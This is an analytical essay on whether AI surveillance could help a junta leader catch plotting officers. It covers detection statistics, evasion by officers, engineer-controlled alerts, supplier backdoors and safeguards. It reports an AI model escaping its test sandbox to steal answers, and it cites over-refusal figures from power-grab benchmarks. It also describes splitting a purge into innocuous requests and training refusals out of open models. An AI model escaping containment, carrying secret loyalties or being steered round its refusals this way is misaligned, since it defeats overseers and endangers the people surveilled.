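The main statistical objection to AI surveillance is that plots are rare. In Anastasopoulos and Lian's example, a system scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is 99% accurate, it will catch nearly all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. They argue that no amount of computing power can change this. A government can lower the threshold for calling someone risky and punish more innocent people, or raise it and miss more enemies.

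A junta leader has far fewer people to watch. Suppose that two of his 200 officers are plotting, and that the software flags 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 5% of loyal officers. On average it will flag 1.8 plotters and 9.9 loyal officers. Each flagged officer then has only a 15% chance of being a plotter, so the leader would usually be wrong to arrest him. But only about twelve officers are flagged, and a small team can follow that many. The leader also needs to find only one plotter to start uncovering the rest of the plot, and the software has a 99% chance of flagging at least one if its errors are independent.

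Running the software repeatedly makes the problem worse. If it runs every week and its mistakes are random, it will flag 93% of the loyal officers at least once within a year. In practice the mistakes would not be random, and the software would keep flagging the same blunt or gloomy men. Either way, the leader would have to decide how many flags to treat as evidence of a plot, and he would have no past plots to base that number on.

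The harm false alarms do to the leader depends on how he responds to them. Arresting a loyal general could provoke the coup he fears. Quietly transferring the general to an embassy, as Amin liked to do with officers he distrusted, is much less risky. A ruler willing to lose ten loyal officers to get rid of two plotters might find the software good enough. The officers would presumably notice the pattern and learn that loyalty did not protect them.

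### What the other officers could do

Officers who suspect that someone reads their messages will stop writing anything revealing. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes research on this problem, the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". In an experiment on censorship in China, AI became less accurate the more censorship and repression there had already been, because frightened people leave less informative data to train on. More data did not easily fix this. Generals can avoid surveillance altogether more easily than most citizens, since they have gardens, drivers and inspection tours, and good reasons to meet in person.

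Meeting in person is also risky and slow, though. Two phones that go silent at the same hour are conspicuous. Plotters who can speak only face to face recruit more slowly, which gives each of them more time to change his mind. A commander in the capital can walk to a colleague's office, but one in a distant garrison needs an excuse to travel. Surveillance could therefore make a coup harder to organize even if it overheard nothing, and it would favor small plots among men who already live close together. Kim Jae-gyu's plot to murder Park Chung-hee in South Korea was of that kind.

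The other members of the junta can get the same language models. China's developers release many of theirs openly, so anyone can download and modify them, as Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) describes. An admiral with a modest budget could run one. But a model is only useful if it has data to analyze, and whoever commands the telephone network, the payment records and the border cameras has far more data than an admiral does. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* describes AI as one layer on top of biometric databases, device tracking and similar systems, many of which are older. Among rulers who share power, control of those older systems would decide who knows more.

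Lian's *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) objects that "seeing is not enforcing" and that a regime's henchmen can shirk, defect or disobey. Most of the purges and coups in the earlier cases support this, since they ended with troops surrounding a building. Davidson and his co-authors would answer that the objection holds only until machines can replace those troops. That is a fair answer about the long run, but no junta has such an army now, so even a leader with perfect information about a plot would still need loyal soldiers to stop it.

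### Engineers, suppliers and foreign states

Gunitsky and Schneier, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2026, think automation shifts a dictator's dependence to the engineers who build, maintain and retrain the AI systems. The ruler cannot judge these engineers' work. Gunitsky calls them "digital praetorians", after the guard that installed and removed Roman emperors. They choose which threats the system flags and what reaches the ruler. They could make a deal with a challenger and delay alerts by a few hours without anyone in the palace noticing.

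*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) finds an older version of the danger at the court of China's Qin dynasty. Zhao Gao, who controlled what the Second Emperor heard, brought him a deer and called it a horse. He then prosecuted the officials who said it was a deer. After that, the emperor could not learn anything Zhao Gao wanted to hide.

In a junta, an air force chief who hears of the system would have only ten staff to bribe, threaten or befriend, and any one of them could tell him nearly everything. The estimate that ten staff would keep a secret 90% of the time assumes that each of them is as discreet as each of the 312 clerks. If being targeted this way raises each one's chance of talking from 1% to 10%, the system stays secret for a year only 35% of the time.

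Most governments would also have to rent the strongest models from abroad. Gunitsky's example is the United Arab Emirates, where the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will run a giant new data center in Abu Dhabi. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on June 30. A junta leader whose surveillance relied on one of them would have lost it for part of that month. Gunitsky notes that foreign suppliers also have an advantage. Byzantine emperors hired Varangians from the north because a foreign guard had no local base and no relatives in a rival faction. Open models reduce the risk of a cut-off, but they are somewhat weaker and require more engineers at home.

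The supplier might also have tampered with the system. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes backdoors, in which a trigger phrase sets off harmful behavior, and more sophisticated secret loyalties. It judged such attacks by governments unlikely at mid-2026 levels of AI, but plausible in the near future. A leader whose software was secretly loyal to someone else might not find out until he was overthrown, as Buhari was by Babangida.

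A more radical objection is that machines cannot be loyal at all. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because virtues such as sacrifice and honor cannot motivate it and it may act against the regime. There is some evidence that AI agents exceed their orders. In July 2026, according to a column in Schneier's archive, an unreleased OpenAI model left its isolated test environment and broke into another company's systems to steal the test's answers. The model was pursuing its assigned task too eagerly, which is different from sedition. But a surveillance program that broke into the defense minister's phone without orders could still cause trouble for the ruler if the minister found out.

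### Safeguards and their weak points

Officers who share power could try to protect themselves while they are still near equals. Davidson and his co-authors recommend sharing the most capable systems among several parties, which in a junta might mean that no member could use the surveillance system alone. Engineers can split the key to a database so that, say, three of four commanders must enter their parts before anyone can search it. The leader would then need two colleagues to agree before he could search the air force chief's messages. They could plausibly agree, since Merino and Mendoza accepted Leigh's removal in 1978. Requiring all four commanders to enter their parts would prevent this, but a commander who really was plotting could then veto any search of his own messages.

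A key split among the junta's members protects only the database it locks. If the leader's men can copy the calls on their way from the telephone company, he can feed them to a second model on a server the other members do not know about.

A simpler precaution is a log that every member can read. It would record the name and time of each search, so the admiral could see that someone had looked him up. The leader would reasonably object that the log would also warn real plotters. Delaying access by a few months would answer that objection, but it might also give him enough time to remove a rival. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026), a formal model of how governments adopt AI, identifies another weakness. Standard procedures and logs deter open violations by making them easier to detect, but they also make the review predictable enough for insiders to study and exploit. Whoever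 wins the next power struggle would also take control of the logs, along with the rest of the system.

Each service could instead have its own system, bought from a different supplier. Davidson and his co-authors similarly advise governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Argentina's commanders each had their own intelligence service, and none of them dominated the others for long. But separate suppliers do little good if one service controls the telephone network. Two suppliers may also have built on the same open model, so that their systems share its hidden flaws. Competing agencies may also be more violent toward the public, as Greitens argues about fragmented security forces.

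The last safeguard would be the AI itself, which could refuse to help one person seize power. Davidson and his co-authors want developers to write rules requiring this and to audit their systems for secret loyalties. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of how AI models respond to requests that would shift power, found that they refused 23.6% of requests for help with a power grab. Individual models' average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%. Some of these refusals reflect general caution, since the models that refused more power grabs also refused more harmless requests. The models were also more reluctant to help when a whole society would lose power, so they may be less likely to refuse a junta leader who wants to take power from a few colleagues.

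Such tests also have gaps. The benchmark in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) has 96 requests in eight categories, including military coups, surveillance states and the suppression of opposition, but no category covers a ruler who spies on the men he governs with.

A leader would rarely need to ask explicitly for help with a purge. He could have one program transcribe calls, another list who met whom, and a third summarize what a certain general thinks about the budget, and each request would look like office work. A model also could not easily tell who was acting within the rules, because a president who faces a real conspiracy and one who wants to get rid of an honest colleague would both ask it to investigate a general. Giving the model more information may not be enough either. So and Imas found that some changes to the instructions reduced the tilt toward the supervisor, but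 a general disclosure of the conflict of interest did not remove it.

A developer's built-in refusals also work only if the ruler uses the model unmodified. With an open model, his engineers can train the refusals out, and the other junta members would have no way of knowing.
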